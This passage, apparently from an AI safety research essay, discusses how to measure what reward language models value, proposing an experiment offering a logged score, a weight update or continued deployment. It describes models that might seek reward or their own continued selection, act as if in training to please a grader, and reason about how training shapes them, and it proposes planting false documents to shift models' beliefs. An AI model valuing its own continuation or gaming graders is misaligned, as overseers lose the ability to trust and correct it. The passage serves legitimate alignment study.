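The payment a model accepts may also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six language models whether they would accept sums from €0.10 to €1,000 as compensation for an inconvenience to a user, such as lost time. Prompting in a language other than English nearly always raised the sum the models accepted, sometimes up to a hundredfold. Letting the models reason step by step made the line between acceptance and refusal noisier. If the amount of logged reward a model would accept is as unstable, a developer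 who measured it in English could badly underpay the same model in another language.

### Number, update or continued use

None of these experiments can tell a developer which reward to deliver. Mallen's account of fitness-seekers for Redwood Research treats a wish for reward and the motives close to it as distinct, with different risks. No published experiment seems to have made a model choose between a high number, a weight update and continued use. A simple version would offer a deployed model three options for the same piece of work:

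| Offer | Logged score | Update | Further use | Who should choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | None | Unchanged | A model that values the number |
| B | 0 | Reinforces the output in a stored copy | Unchanged | A model that values reinforcement |
| C | 0 | None | Six more months of code review | A model that values being selected |

The developer would have to carry out whichever offer the model chose and vary the order and wording of the offers. A model that acts as if it's in training might pick the offer it thinks a grader would prefer, so the developer would also need to include some tasks on which a grader would clearly favour one offer.

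There are early signs that models can think about training updates. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation whose researchers worked on the o3 study, reported in an October 2026 paper that a model called GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training shape its future behaviour. A model must be able to think about this to value reinforcement, but doing so doesn't mean it wants the change.

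Since models often distrust what a prompt tells them, the belief-changing method might work better than direct offers. Højmark and colleagues suggest that it could also measure dispositions other than reward-seeking. One copy of a model could read documents saying that scores from deployment are only logged, a second that they feed training updates, and a third that they decide which version stays in service. If only the second copy worked for a high score, that would be good evidence that the model values updates and that a logged score wouldn't count as payment to it. But at least two of the three sets of documents would have to be false, and false documents about reward could give models a reason to doubt later offers.
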